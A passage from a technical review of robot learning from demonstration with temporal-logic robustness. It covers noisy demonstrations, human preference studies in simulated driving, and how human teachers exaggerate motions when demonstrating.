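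The objection also applies to robustness. Although robustness is formally defined, the claim that people prefer larger margins is empirical, as is the claim that noise lowers performance.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) recognised in a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, that how much damage noise does depends on whether it hits vital states, and that noisy runs may not cover the full range of poor behaviour. They instead degraded trajectories systematically and recovered rewards that matched the true ones at least as well as before.

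Methods that learn from rankings can tolerate some mistakes. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced the ranking step in D-REX, found that this step tolerated having about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Six demonstrations form 15 pairs, so moving one exaggerated demonstration from fourth place to first puts 20% of them in the wrong order. The test also swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random, whereas exaggeration always moves the same kind of demonstration up the ranking.

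### Comparing demonstrators with one another

Newer work can avoid assumptions about noise. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each person mixes good and poor actions in a fixed but unknown proportion. Their method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict who produced each action. Suppose A acts well 80% of the time and B 20%, and both supply equal amounts of data. A good action then comes from A with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.2, so the classifier's prediction indicates how good the action is. The method estimates the proportions and the quality of the actions in turn, then uses the quality scores to train a robot.

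The data would look the same if B were the skilled one, so an expert has to judge a few actions. The main experiments used five, though one worked about as well. If A exaggerates by swinging wide and B doesn't, the method can separate their habits, but it relies on the expert's answers to determine which habit counts as good. If everyone swings equally wide, the method has no difference to detect.

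Pan and colleagues simulated six demonstrators on four movement tasks. When only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, their method scored 5,932 on the four-legged robot task, while other methods given the mixed data scored at most 1,473. A standard imitation learner given only the good actions scored 5,542. However, they created the data by mixing actions from one good policy and one poor policy, exactly as their method assumes. They also set the share of actions to treat as good to its true average, which a user with real recordings wouldn't know.

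### The methods side by side

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrations | Other input | Failed demonstration | Exaggerated demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness ranking (LfD-STL) | Larger margins mean better performance | Formulas and priorities | Usually ranks low | Ranks high |
| Trajectory repair | Failures lie close to good motions | Specification, rough motion model | Moves to a nearby path that satisfies the specification | Stays as it is, without extra credit |
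| Explanation by cost | People succeed at close to the lowest cost | Form of the cost, motion model | Loosens the inferred limit | Tightens the limit, unless someone else passes closer |
| Learning from uncertain recordings | At most k recorded values are wrong | Good and bad labels, k | Counts as a recording error or stays unexplained | Looks like any other success |
| D-REX | People beat chance, and noise makes the copy worse | Environment for test runs | Lowers the quality of the copy | Can raise or lower the reward for clearance |
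| Self-supervised reward regression | Performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise grows | Environment for test runs | Distorts the initial reward | Can carry over from the initial reward |
| LEOS-IL | People mix good and poor actions in different proportions | Who gave each demonstration, one to five expert answers, environment | Its poor actions should score low | Depends on the expert's answers |

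## Studies of whether robustness agrees with human judgement

Ranking demonstrations by robustness assumes that people see a larger margin as better performance. Testing this requires people to watch motions and judge them, because in simulated robot studies the experimenters score the motions with the same formulas or with rewards they wrote. Few STL studies have collected human judgements, and the main ones concern driving.

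### The PeGLearn driving survey

Puranic and colleagues ran a survey to check whether PeGLearn orders requirements as people do. One author drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and recorded 15 videos of about 30 seconds each. The videos formed three batches of five, each batch with one style of driving. The requirements were to stay within 0.3 m of the lane centre, obey a 65 mph speed limit and keep at least 15 m from any car in front.

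The study recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 146 who finished the survey and named the car's colour correctly. Each participant watched one batch and rated every video from 1 to 5 on each requirement. They then ranked the requirements from 1 to 3 for the batch as a whole.

The mismatch score is the share of the three requirements to which the participant and the algorithm gave different ranks.

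| Source of the ordering | Average mismatch | Requirements ranked differently, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| PeGLearn | 0.475 | 1.4 |
| Random ordering | 0.660 | 2.0 |
| Clustering | 0.724 | 2.2 |

PeGLearn's lead over both alternatives was statistically significant, but a mismatch near one half is still a lot of disagreement. With three possible ranks, a random ordering should misplace each requirement two-thirds of the time, and PeGLearn's error is only about 28% lower. When neither ordering has ties, the smallest possible disagreement is a swap of two requirements, which scores 0.67. If every participant either agreed with PeGLearn completely or differed by one swap, then 71% differed.

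The clustering method was a weak baseline. It splits the drives into two groups and gives most weight to the requirement that best separates them. Because the drives in a batch were alike, a requirement that the driver met well every time would get almost no weight. A better comparison would have been one fixed ordering for all three batches, or the orderings of other participants. PeGLearn produced only three orderings, one per batch, so the survey tested it on very few cases despite having 146 participants.

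The ranking question also asked participants both to rate the driving in the five videos and to say how they would prioritise the requirements if they were driving. Someone who cares most about distance, and has just watched a driver follow too closely, would rank distance low when rating the driving but high when giving their own priorities.

Some of the disagreement may come from the formulas. Suppose a driver stays exactly in the lane centre, keeps between 5 and 24 m/s and never gets too close to another car. The lane margin is 0.3 m, the speed margin is 5 m/s, and the distance margin is 0, the highest value its true-or-false signal allows. If tanh is applied directly to these margins, they become 0.29, 1.00 and 0, and PeGLearn would rank speed first and distance last, whatever the driver cared about.

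Perfect agreement would have shown only that people and PeGLearn order the three requirements alike, not that a drive with more room to spare looks better to people than one with less. The participants' 2,190 ratings of single videos could test that, but Puranic and colleagues compare only the orderings.

### Learning from choices between two trajectories

Asking people to choose between two motions is a more direct test. The standard model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If trajectories A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

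P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, which D-REX also uses to compare runs. Its normaliser is easy to compute because it has only two terms. As with demonstrations, a constant subtracted from both scores cancels, so we can't infer a threshold from these choices when the score is a plain margin.

Karagulle and colleagues used choices to learn the weights in weighted STL. They wanted the preferred trajectory in each pair to have the higher weighted robustness, and they looked for the weights that achieved this for as many pairs as possible. Counting pairs gives a search algorithm no slope to follow, so they replaced the count with a steep logistic function of the difference Δ between the preferred and rejected trajectories' scores:

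loss = 1 / (1 + exp(M · (Δ − ε)))

M is a large number that makes the curve steep, and ε = 0.01 is a small lead the preferred trajectory must have. A second term in the loss penalizes large weights. The table compares the logistic loss, using M = 100 as an example, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, −ln P.

| Lead of the preferred trajectory, Δ | Steep logistic loss | Bradley-Terry probability of the choice | Bradley-Terry loss |
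|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −0.05 | 1.00 | 49% | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 51% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 95% | 0.05 |

The steep loss depends almost entirely on which trajectory scores higher. Once the preferred trajectory scores slightly higher, increasing its lead barely lowers the loss, so a very large margin in one trajectory can't dominate the fit as it can when demonstrations are weighted by exp(β · ρ). The direction of the preference still matters, because the score rises with the margin.

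Karagulle and colleagues also tried a simpler search, in which they drew 1,000 random sets of weights and picked one that ordered the training pairs well.

### Two driving scenes

Karagulle and colleagues simulated two driving scenes, one with a car approaching a stop sign and the other with a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. For each scene, they generated 100 trajectories that obeyed the traffic rule and made 50 pairs of visibly different trajectories. Eight people per scene, all aged 25 to 35 and three-quarters of them men, chose between the trajectories in each pair. The researchers trained on 35 of each person's choices and tested on the other 15, using ten random splits.

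The study compared its method with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both baselines used ordinary robustness and the frequencies in the car's motion as inputs, so the comparison doesn't show what robustness adds.

| Method | Test accuracy, stop sign | Test accuracy, pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradients | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
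| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

All the methods did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the differences between them are small. On a test of 15 pairs, 1.3 percentage points is a fifth of a pair and 3 points is less than half a pair. With only eight participants, it would be unwise to conclude that weighted STL predicts choices better than the other methods. But it predicts them about as well, and it guarantees that a lawful trajectory outranks an unlawful one.

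In the stop-sign safety test, weighted STL made no mistakes, while the other two methods often preferred unlawful approaches. But the test always counted the lawful approach as correct, so it measures agreement with the traffic rule. Karagulle and colleagues note that drivers sometimes prefer to roll through a stop sign, and for such a driver, a model with a perfect score would sometimes go against the driver's preference.

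### Do people prefer more margin?

The most direct test of whether robustness agrees with human judgement would be how accurately plain, unweighted robustness predicts people's choices. Karagulle and colleagues plot this accuracy for four participants but leave it out of their table of averages. They report that the learned weights improved on it, but some improvement on the training pairs is to be expected, since equal weights are one of the many settings available. It remains unknown whether plain robustness predicted choices nearly as well as the learned weights or hardly better than chance.

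The stop-sign formula offers an indirect clue. It requires the car to stop on the lawful side of the line, stay there, and never reverse. As printed, the rule against reversing is "always v ≥ 0", which has a margin of 0 as soon as the car stops. Every lawful approach would then score 0, so the program presumably treated this part as true or false, as it did the requirement to stop. In that case, the formula reduces to

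score = distance from the line when stopped × factor for the stopping time

The weights determine the factor, which stays the same or falls the later the car stops. With equal weights it is constant, so plain robustness ranks the cars only by how far from the line they stop. Learned weights can add a preference for stopping early, but not for stopping closer to the line.

If this reconstruction is right, an accuracy of 77% suggests that participants usually preferred cars that stopped earlier or further back. That supports using margins within the range of the simulated trajectories, but not far beyond it, because a car that stopped 30 m short of the line would score even higher, and few passengers would want that.

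For the pedestrian crossing, a car gains margin by stopping further from the crossing or driving further below the speed limit. People may well want extra room when someone is on the road, which could be one reason accuracy was higher there. Accuracy could also have been higher because the pairs were easier.

### When people contradict themselves

Karagulle and colleagues asked participants the same 50 questions about the stop-sign scene twice. They found that every method was worse at predicting the answers of less consistent participants, as expected, since no model can predict answers given at random.

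How consistently people answer limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. Suppose someone gives the same answer twice for 80% of the pairs. If they are equally unsure about every pair, they choose the option they usually prefer about 89% of the time, and no model can be right more often than that. If they are certain about 60% of the pairs and choose at random for the rest, the limit is 80%, and an accuracy of 77% could be close to the best possible. Participants answered the pedestrian questions only once, so their consistency on those questions can't be checked.

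People can also answer inconsistently because they are indifferent. If someone finds clearances of 0.7 m and 1.9 m equally good but has to pick one, a single answer looks like a preference. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, object that the Bradley-Terry model puts all outcomes in one complete order. They let a person call two outcomes equally good or impossible to compare. In their example of a robot pollinating a garden, the owner can't compare pollinating only tulips with pollinating two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. Their method has no margins, but the same choice of answers would suit a study of clearance. If people often called 0.7 m and 1.9 m equally good, the score ought to level off.

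### Fewer questions and noisy answers

Karagulle and colleagues found that even 50 questions could overwhelm participants. Later in 2024, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, reduced the number to at most 12 by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. The method works as follows:

1. Draw many random sets of weights and treat them all as equally probable.
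2. Ask the person to compare the two trajectories whose comparison should reveal most about the weights.
3. Update the probability of each set of weights with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat until one set reaches a probability of 99% or the questions run out.

Step 3 puts weighted robustness in the exponent of the Bradley-Terry model. This is a true robustness likelihood, but of a choice between two recordings rather than of a demonstration.

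They allow for people answering inconsistently by adjusting the scale of the weights, which acts as β. They set the scale so that if an answer contradicts a set of weights, its probability under those weights is at most u. With u = 0.01, one such answer lowers the odds of that set, relative to a set that agrees with the answer, by a factor of at least 99. With u = 0.36, the minimum factor is only 1.8. In simulations, a small u produced weights that fitted the answers already given but predicted others badly, so they used 0.36 with people.

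This limit doesn't constrain the model when the scores are far apart. If a set of weights scores one trajectory 5 higher than the other, the model gives the opposite choice a probability of 0.7%, so a single such choice almost rules out those weights. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues prove that the most probable weights agree with the best-fitting ones on at least 56% of the questions at u = 0.36. But their proof assumes that the best-fitting weights agree with every answer, which is unlikely when people answer inconsistently.

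They also simulated people who sometimes answered at random. After at most 12 questions, the method identified the right weights in 96% of runs for a pedestrian scene and 97% for an overtaking scene. These simulated people made mistakes only when the two scores left some doubt, which is the kind of error built into the model. Someone who finds very wide margins excessive would instead confidently reject the trajectory with the highest score.

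In the human study, 11 participants sat in a driving simulator with its motion switched off and compared recordings by professional racing drivers, 17 for each scene. After the training questions, each participant compared the trajectory that the model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest, one from the middle of the ranking and a random one.

The learned weights matched 94% of the training answers and 79% of the 63 new ones. In 12 of the 21 completed sessions, the model predicted all three new answers correctly; guessing would do this one time in eight. When the model had reached its 99% confidence threshold, it predicted 86% of the new answers correctly.

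This is encouraging evidence that people like the trajectory the model predicts they will like, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the ranking. For one participant, the learned score ranked two similar approaches to the crossing second and eleventh. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues take this as a sign that temporal logic captures subtle differences, but the questions they logged never included that pair, so nobody checked whether people see the difference. They also don't report how well unweighted robustness would have done.

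### Fitting as many answers as possible

Random sampling may miss the best weights, so Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay developed a method in 2025 that can find weights satisfying the largest possible number of comparisons. Weights multiply one another in a nested formula, and the method takes logarithms to turn these products into sums. Logarithms also preserve the order of positive scores. For negative scores, which indicate violations, the method takes the logarithm of the absolute value and reverses the order. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which a standard solver can solve to a proven optimum given enough time.

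The researchers tested this method on a simulated robot and on Formula 1 results, and did not ask people for their preferences in either test. For the robot, they made up preferences for five pairs of trajectories, then reversed one, then all five. Each version led to a different route. They present this as sensitivity to small changes in preference, but it also means that one careless answer in five can change the robot's route.

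In the Formula 1 test, the method learned from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and predicted the order of the 2025 race. For cars that started and finished, it ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, compared with an average of 86.7% for random sampling. On the 2025 race, it did slightly worse than random sampling, with 81.7% compared with an average of 82.5%. When the other cars were included, it beat random sampling on both the training races and the 2025 race, by 6.5 percentage points on the latter. The solver stopped after four hours, so the weights it found may not be optimal.

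A better fit to past comparisons therefore didn't always give better predictions. Overfitting is a greater risk with people, because their answers contain mistakes that an optimal fit will tend to reproduce. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues had avoided maximising agreement with past answers for this reason. Race results are also an unusually favourable case for robustness. No driver loses a place by lapping too fast, so the results can't show whether people find a margin excessive.

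### Drivers and passengers

The participants in all these studies judged driving by someone else or by a simulator. Methods such as LfD-STL learn from what people do, which may differ from what they like. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu, Yang and colleagues, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, for the finding that drivers tend to want an autonomous car to have a different driving style from their own. They give this as a reason to ask people for comparisons instead of demonstrations.

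The difference affects how we interpret a margin. Suppose a woman passes cyclists at 0.7 m when she drives but wants 1.2 m when she is a passenger. A robot that copies her driving accurately will make her uneasy, while one that favours her widest passes may happen to please her. Her choices as a passenger would then agree with robustness, even though she did not intend the wide passes she made as a driver.

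To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same people drive a route, say how much room they meant to leave, and then choose between recordings that differ only in clearance. None of the studies above did this. The PeGLearn videos came from an author, and the recordings in the simulator study came from racing drivers given instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious".

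## Experiments on people who exaggerate when they demonstrate

People may act differently when they know a learner is watching than when they only want to finish the task. After touching raw chicken, a cook who is teaching may wash their hands much longer than necessary so that nobody misses the step. A learner that scores recordings by robustness doesn't account for this motive, so it will treat the longer wash as better hygiene.

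### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, built a Bayesian model of such a teacher. It starts with a person who simply does the task and follows the Boltzmann model. An observer who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from a trajectory τ. The teacher anticipates the observer's inference and favours trajectories that lead to the right answer:

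P(teacher shows τ | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | τ)^α

At α = 0 the teacher chooses trajectories at random, and as α grows the teacher increasingly favors the most informative one. For example, the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random samples of even numbers, but only the second would help someone learn what "even" means.

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move around a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. Any path that ends at the goal identifies it, but some paths seem for a while to lead elsewhere. For two of the goals, the showing group took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group also swerved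 more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment, with 58 participants after exclusions, used a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points per step. People who only did the task took efficient routes to the goal. People who demonstrated it wandered across several safe colours and went back and forth between them, revisiting cells 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who only did the task. Both groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. People may exaggerate less in real tasks, where detours take time.

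Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of trajectories to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. Overall, it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, so exaggeration can help even a learner that makes no allowance for it. But the algorithm mainly had to work out which colours were safe, and crossing a safe tile five times is stronger evidence that its colour is safe. When someone exaggerates by staying very far from an obstacle, such a learner can overestimate how much room they want.

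In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) found that human learners benefited too. They showed new participants all 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment. The odds of judging a colour correctly were 1.5 times higher for demonstrations from the showing group. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the demonstrations themselves.

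Teaching can also make people take more risks. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports another experiment, in which 80 people crossed grids with dangerous red tiles and green tiles that could carry them over the next tile. "Strong" green tiles did this three-quarters of the time, and "weak" ones did it one-quarter of the time. People who had to show a partner the strength of their green tiles jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Their demonstrations more than doubled observers' odds of identifying the strength correctly.

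A jump that may end on a red tile has little or no safety margin. If demonstrators took similar risks in an STL task, some of the most instructive demonstrations would rank near the bottom by robustness.

### What teachers choose to exaggerate

People seem to exaggerate the feature they are teaching but not the others. In *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022) asked skilled pianists to play a short piece several times as if performing for an audience and several times as if teaching students. They analysed 31 pianists in the first of two experiments.

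| Feature | Performing | Teaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between staccato (detached) notes | 128 ms | 134 ms | 4% larger |
| Rise in key speed from soft to loud | 20.9 | 24.3 | 16% larger |
| Fall in key speed from loud to soft | 11.7 | 14.1 | 21% larger |

When the pianists taught loudness, they didn't significantly change how smoothly they connected the notes. This supports the inference that the feature a teacher exaggerates is the one that matters to them. But the inference didn't work for every feature, because the pianists didn't significantly exaggerate legato, in which the notes run together.

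These small changes in behaviour can change the margin a lot. If the limit is 0.5 m and a person normally passes at 0.6 m, passing 20% wider, at 0.72 m, more than doubles the margin, from 0.10 m to 0.22 m.

*Toward the markerless and automatic analysis of kinematic features* describes an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues in which people performed 31 everyday actions, such as brushing their hair, and believed throughout that someone was watching. They moved their hands higher when they thought the observer wanted to learn, so being watched alone does not explain the exaggeration.

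People also adapt their movements when they teach robots. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, demonstrations took 9.8 seconds on average when the manner of the action mattered and 6.6 seconds when only the result did. The movements also covered more range when the manner mattered. But the experiment compared different actions, and some of them may take longer anyway.

### Paths that reveal their goal

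Roboticists have also made robots exaggerate for human observers. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, measure legibility as the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the motion:

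legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at the start, so early clues count for more. The probability calculation assumes that the observer expects efficient motion. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each one is proportional to exp(−extra cost), where the extra cost is how much the motion so far raises the minimum total cost of reaching that goal.

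Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for an object at (1, 4), with another object at (−1, 4), and the cost is the length of the path. Halfway along the straight route, at (0.5, 2), the observer assigns a 61% probability that the hand is reaching for the object on the right. If the path instead bends outwards through (1.5, 2), the probability at that point is 76%, and the whole path is only 11% longer.

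Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea with 432 people recruited online. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combines speed and accuracy, the bent paths averaged 6.75 and the direct paths 5.73, while random guessing would give 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small. Other participants rated the direct paths as closer to what they expected, except in the videos of the two-armed robot.

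A second study recruited 320 people and found that bending the path more helped only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. A demonstrator who exaggerates too much may likewise give a learner the wrong idea of the task.

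Exaggerating the goal can also reduce the margin for another requirement. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a simulated scene, the legible path passed closer to it than the expected path did, because this made the goal clearer. If a person demonstrated the legible path, the STL margin for the obstacle would be smaller even though the person cared about the obstacle just as much.

### A pass at 1.5 metres

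None of the studies cited here measured exaggeration with STL robustness. Their results come from grid, piano, gesture and reaching tasks, so applying them to clearance is an inference.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to pass 0.6 m from an obstacle in everyday use, but demonstrates with a distance of 1.5 m to make it obvious that the robot must avoid the obstacle. The formula requires at least 0.5 m, so the margin is 1.0 m in the teaching demonstration and would be 0.1 m in an ordinary one.

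The model of Ho and colleagues can explain this choice. Suppose that people who are simply doing the task choose among three clearances with these probabilities:

| Clearance | Obstacle doesn't matter | Person wants 0.6 m | Person wants 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 70% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.6 m | 28% | 70% | 18% |
| 1.5 m | 2% | 20% | 80% |

The teacher expects the learner to consider only whether the obstacle matters, and so to compare the first two columns of probabilities. A pass at 0.6 m would then give a 71% probability that the obstacle matters, and a pass at 1.5 m would give 91%. With α = 1, a teacher who wants to pass at 0.6 m therefore passes at 1.5 m in 52% of demonstrations, instead of 20%.

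The wide pass is poor evidence of how much room the teacher wants. Suppose the learner treats the pass as ordinary behaviour and picks the more probable explanation. Teaching then raises its chance of correctly deciding that the obstacle matters from 90% to 93%, but lowers its chance of correctly choosing between 0.6 and 1.5 m of room from 80% to 48%.

The next table compares three learners. Each is given either the teaching demonstration alone or that demonstration and an ordinary pass at 0.6 m. The learner that models teaching is given labels that distinguish the teaching demonstration from the ordinary one, and it assigns equal prior probability to 0.6 m and 1.5 m.

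| Learner | Average clearance, teaching demonstration only | Average clearance, both demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights each demonstration by exp(2 · margin) | 1.50 m | 1.37 m |
| Checks satisfaction only and weights equally | 1.50 m | 1.05 m |
| Models the teacher as teaching | 1.12 m | 0.83 m |

When given both demonstrations, the margin-based learner puts 86% of the weight on the teaching demonstration, because exponential weighting always favours large margins. If it used the margin as a reward and planned its own path, it could go even wider than 1.5 m. The satisfaction-only learner doesn't favour large margins, but it still imitates a pass that nobody wants in use. If it planned the shortest satisfying path instead, it would pass at 0.5 m, slightly closer than the teacher would like.

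Modelling the teacher helps, but this learner still can't recover the 0.6 m from the teaching demonstration alone. It gives 0.6 m a probability of 43%, because a teacher who wants 1.5 m would also pass at 1.5 m most of the time. Adding the ordinary demonstration, which carries most of the information about the amount, raises the probability to 74%.

### Which requirement matters, and by how much

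Exaggeration is most useful when the learner doesn't yet know what matters. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an extreme example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell. A teacher who behaves optimally goes to the right-hand end and moves between the last two cells. Going to the left-hand end looks the same to this learner, so it may end up with an average reward of −0.75 per step instead of 0.75. If the teacher instead moves between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the teacher earns less, but the learner's worst case is only −0.25.

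A complete STL formula already specifies that the obstacle matters, so a learner given one gains little new information from the wide pass and may still infer the wrong clearance from it. This is the strongest reason against rewarding the extra margin in methods where the designer supplies both the formula and the priorities.

The case is less clear for methods that infer priorities, such as PeGLearn. If teachers exaggerate what they consider important, a large margin is a reasonable sign of priority, but a margin may also be large because the requirement is easy to satisfy. Comparing each person's teaching demonstration with their ordinary one could distinguish these explanations. If the obstacle margin rises from 0.1 to 1.0 m while the margin to a distant wall stays at 3 m, the change suggests that the obstacle matters more to the teacher, although the wall has the larger margin. The learner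 could then infer the priority from the change and the clearance from the ordinary demonstration. None of the studies here tested this.

Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, used a similar pair of recordings with human learners. They first showed learners a musician's practice version of a short piece, then a version the musician had played either to teach it or to perform it for an audience. A learner who copies would reproduce the exaggerated timing, while one who reconstructs the ordinary action would remove it. People don't always remove exaggeration, since *Moving higher and higher* reports that watching needlessly high movements affects imitators' own movements.

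Teachers can also be informative without exaggerating. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed an artificial teacher that always behaves optimally but chooses the starting point and demonstration that will correct the learner most. In a simulated driving task, the learner progressed much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations. In the obstacle example, a teacher could pick a scene where the shortest path runs through the obstacle, then pass it at exactly 0.6 m. The detour would show that the obstacle matters and how much room the teacher wants.

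The teacher could also just say "0.6 metres". *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information, although language was impaired more when teacher and learner perceived the situation differently.

### Mistaking doing for teaching

A learner often can't tell whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: assuming that people are teaching when they are only doing the task, or the reverse. They proved that, under certain conditions, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst:

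1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot assumes doing.
3. The person does the task, and the robot assumes doing.
4. The person does the task, and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof has three steps. The first case is at least as good as the second because its robot responds optimally to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because a person who teaches is trying to help a robot that assumes the person is just doing the task. The third is at least as good as the fourth because its robot responds optimally to someone doing the task. Wrongly assuming teaching (the fourth case) is therefore never better than wrongly ignoring it (the second).

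Milli and Dragan tested this on the coloured-tile data. As predicted, the robot inferred the rewards significantly less accurately when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching than when it wrongly assumed that they were not. More surprisingly, assuming that people were teaching gave slightly worse results even when they were, though this difference was not significant.

One reason is that not everyone told to teach does so as the model predicts. The teaching model described 70% of them better than the doing model did, while the doing model was better for 90% of those who only did the task. In simulations with this mixture of teachers, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the robot that assumed teaching would still have been ahead at 90%.

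A more accurate model of the teachers' behaviour didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring its causes. In their small example, one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but assigns the true causes a lower probability.

These results favour a learner that assumes ordinary behaviour, but they don't justify treating the margin as a score. The proof requires that teaching doesn't harm such a learner. In the 1.5 m example, teaching does harm the learner when it has to choose the clearance, because the teacher was trying to resolve a different uncertainty. A robustness learner also differs from the robot in the experiment because it assumes from the start that more margin is better, whereas the robot had to infer which rewards explained people's behaviour.

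Later work doesn't seem to have repeated Milli and Dragan's comparison, with or without STL. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that legible robot motion can draw more informative feedback from people, but that its effects on the nature and quality of that feedback are largely unexplored. The roles are reversed in that study, where the robot exaggerates and the person corrects it. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses Dragan and Srinivasa's measure of legibility, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) repeats their warning that exaggerated motion can make a goal clearer but the motion less predictable.
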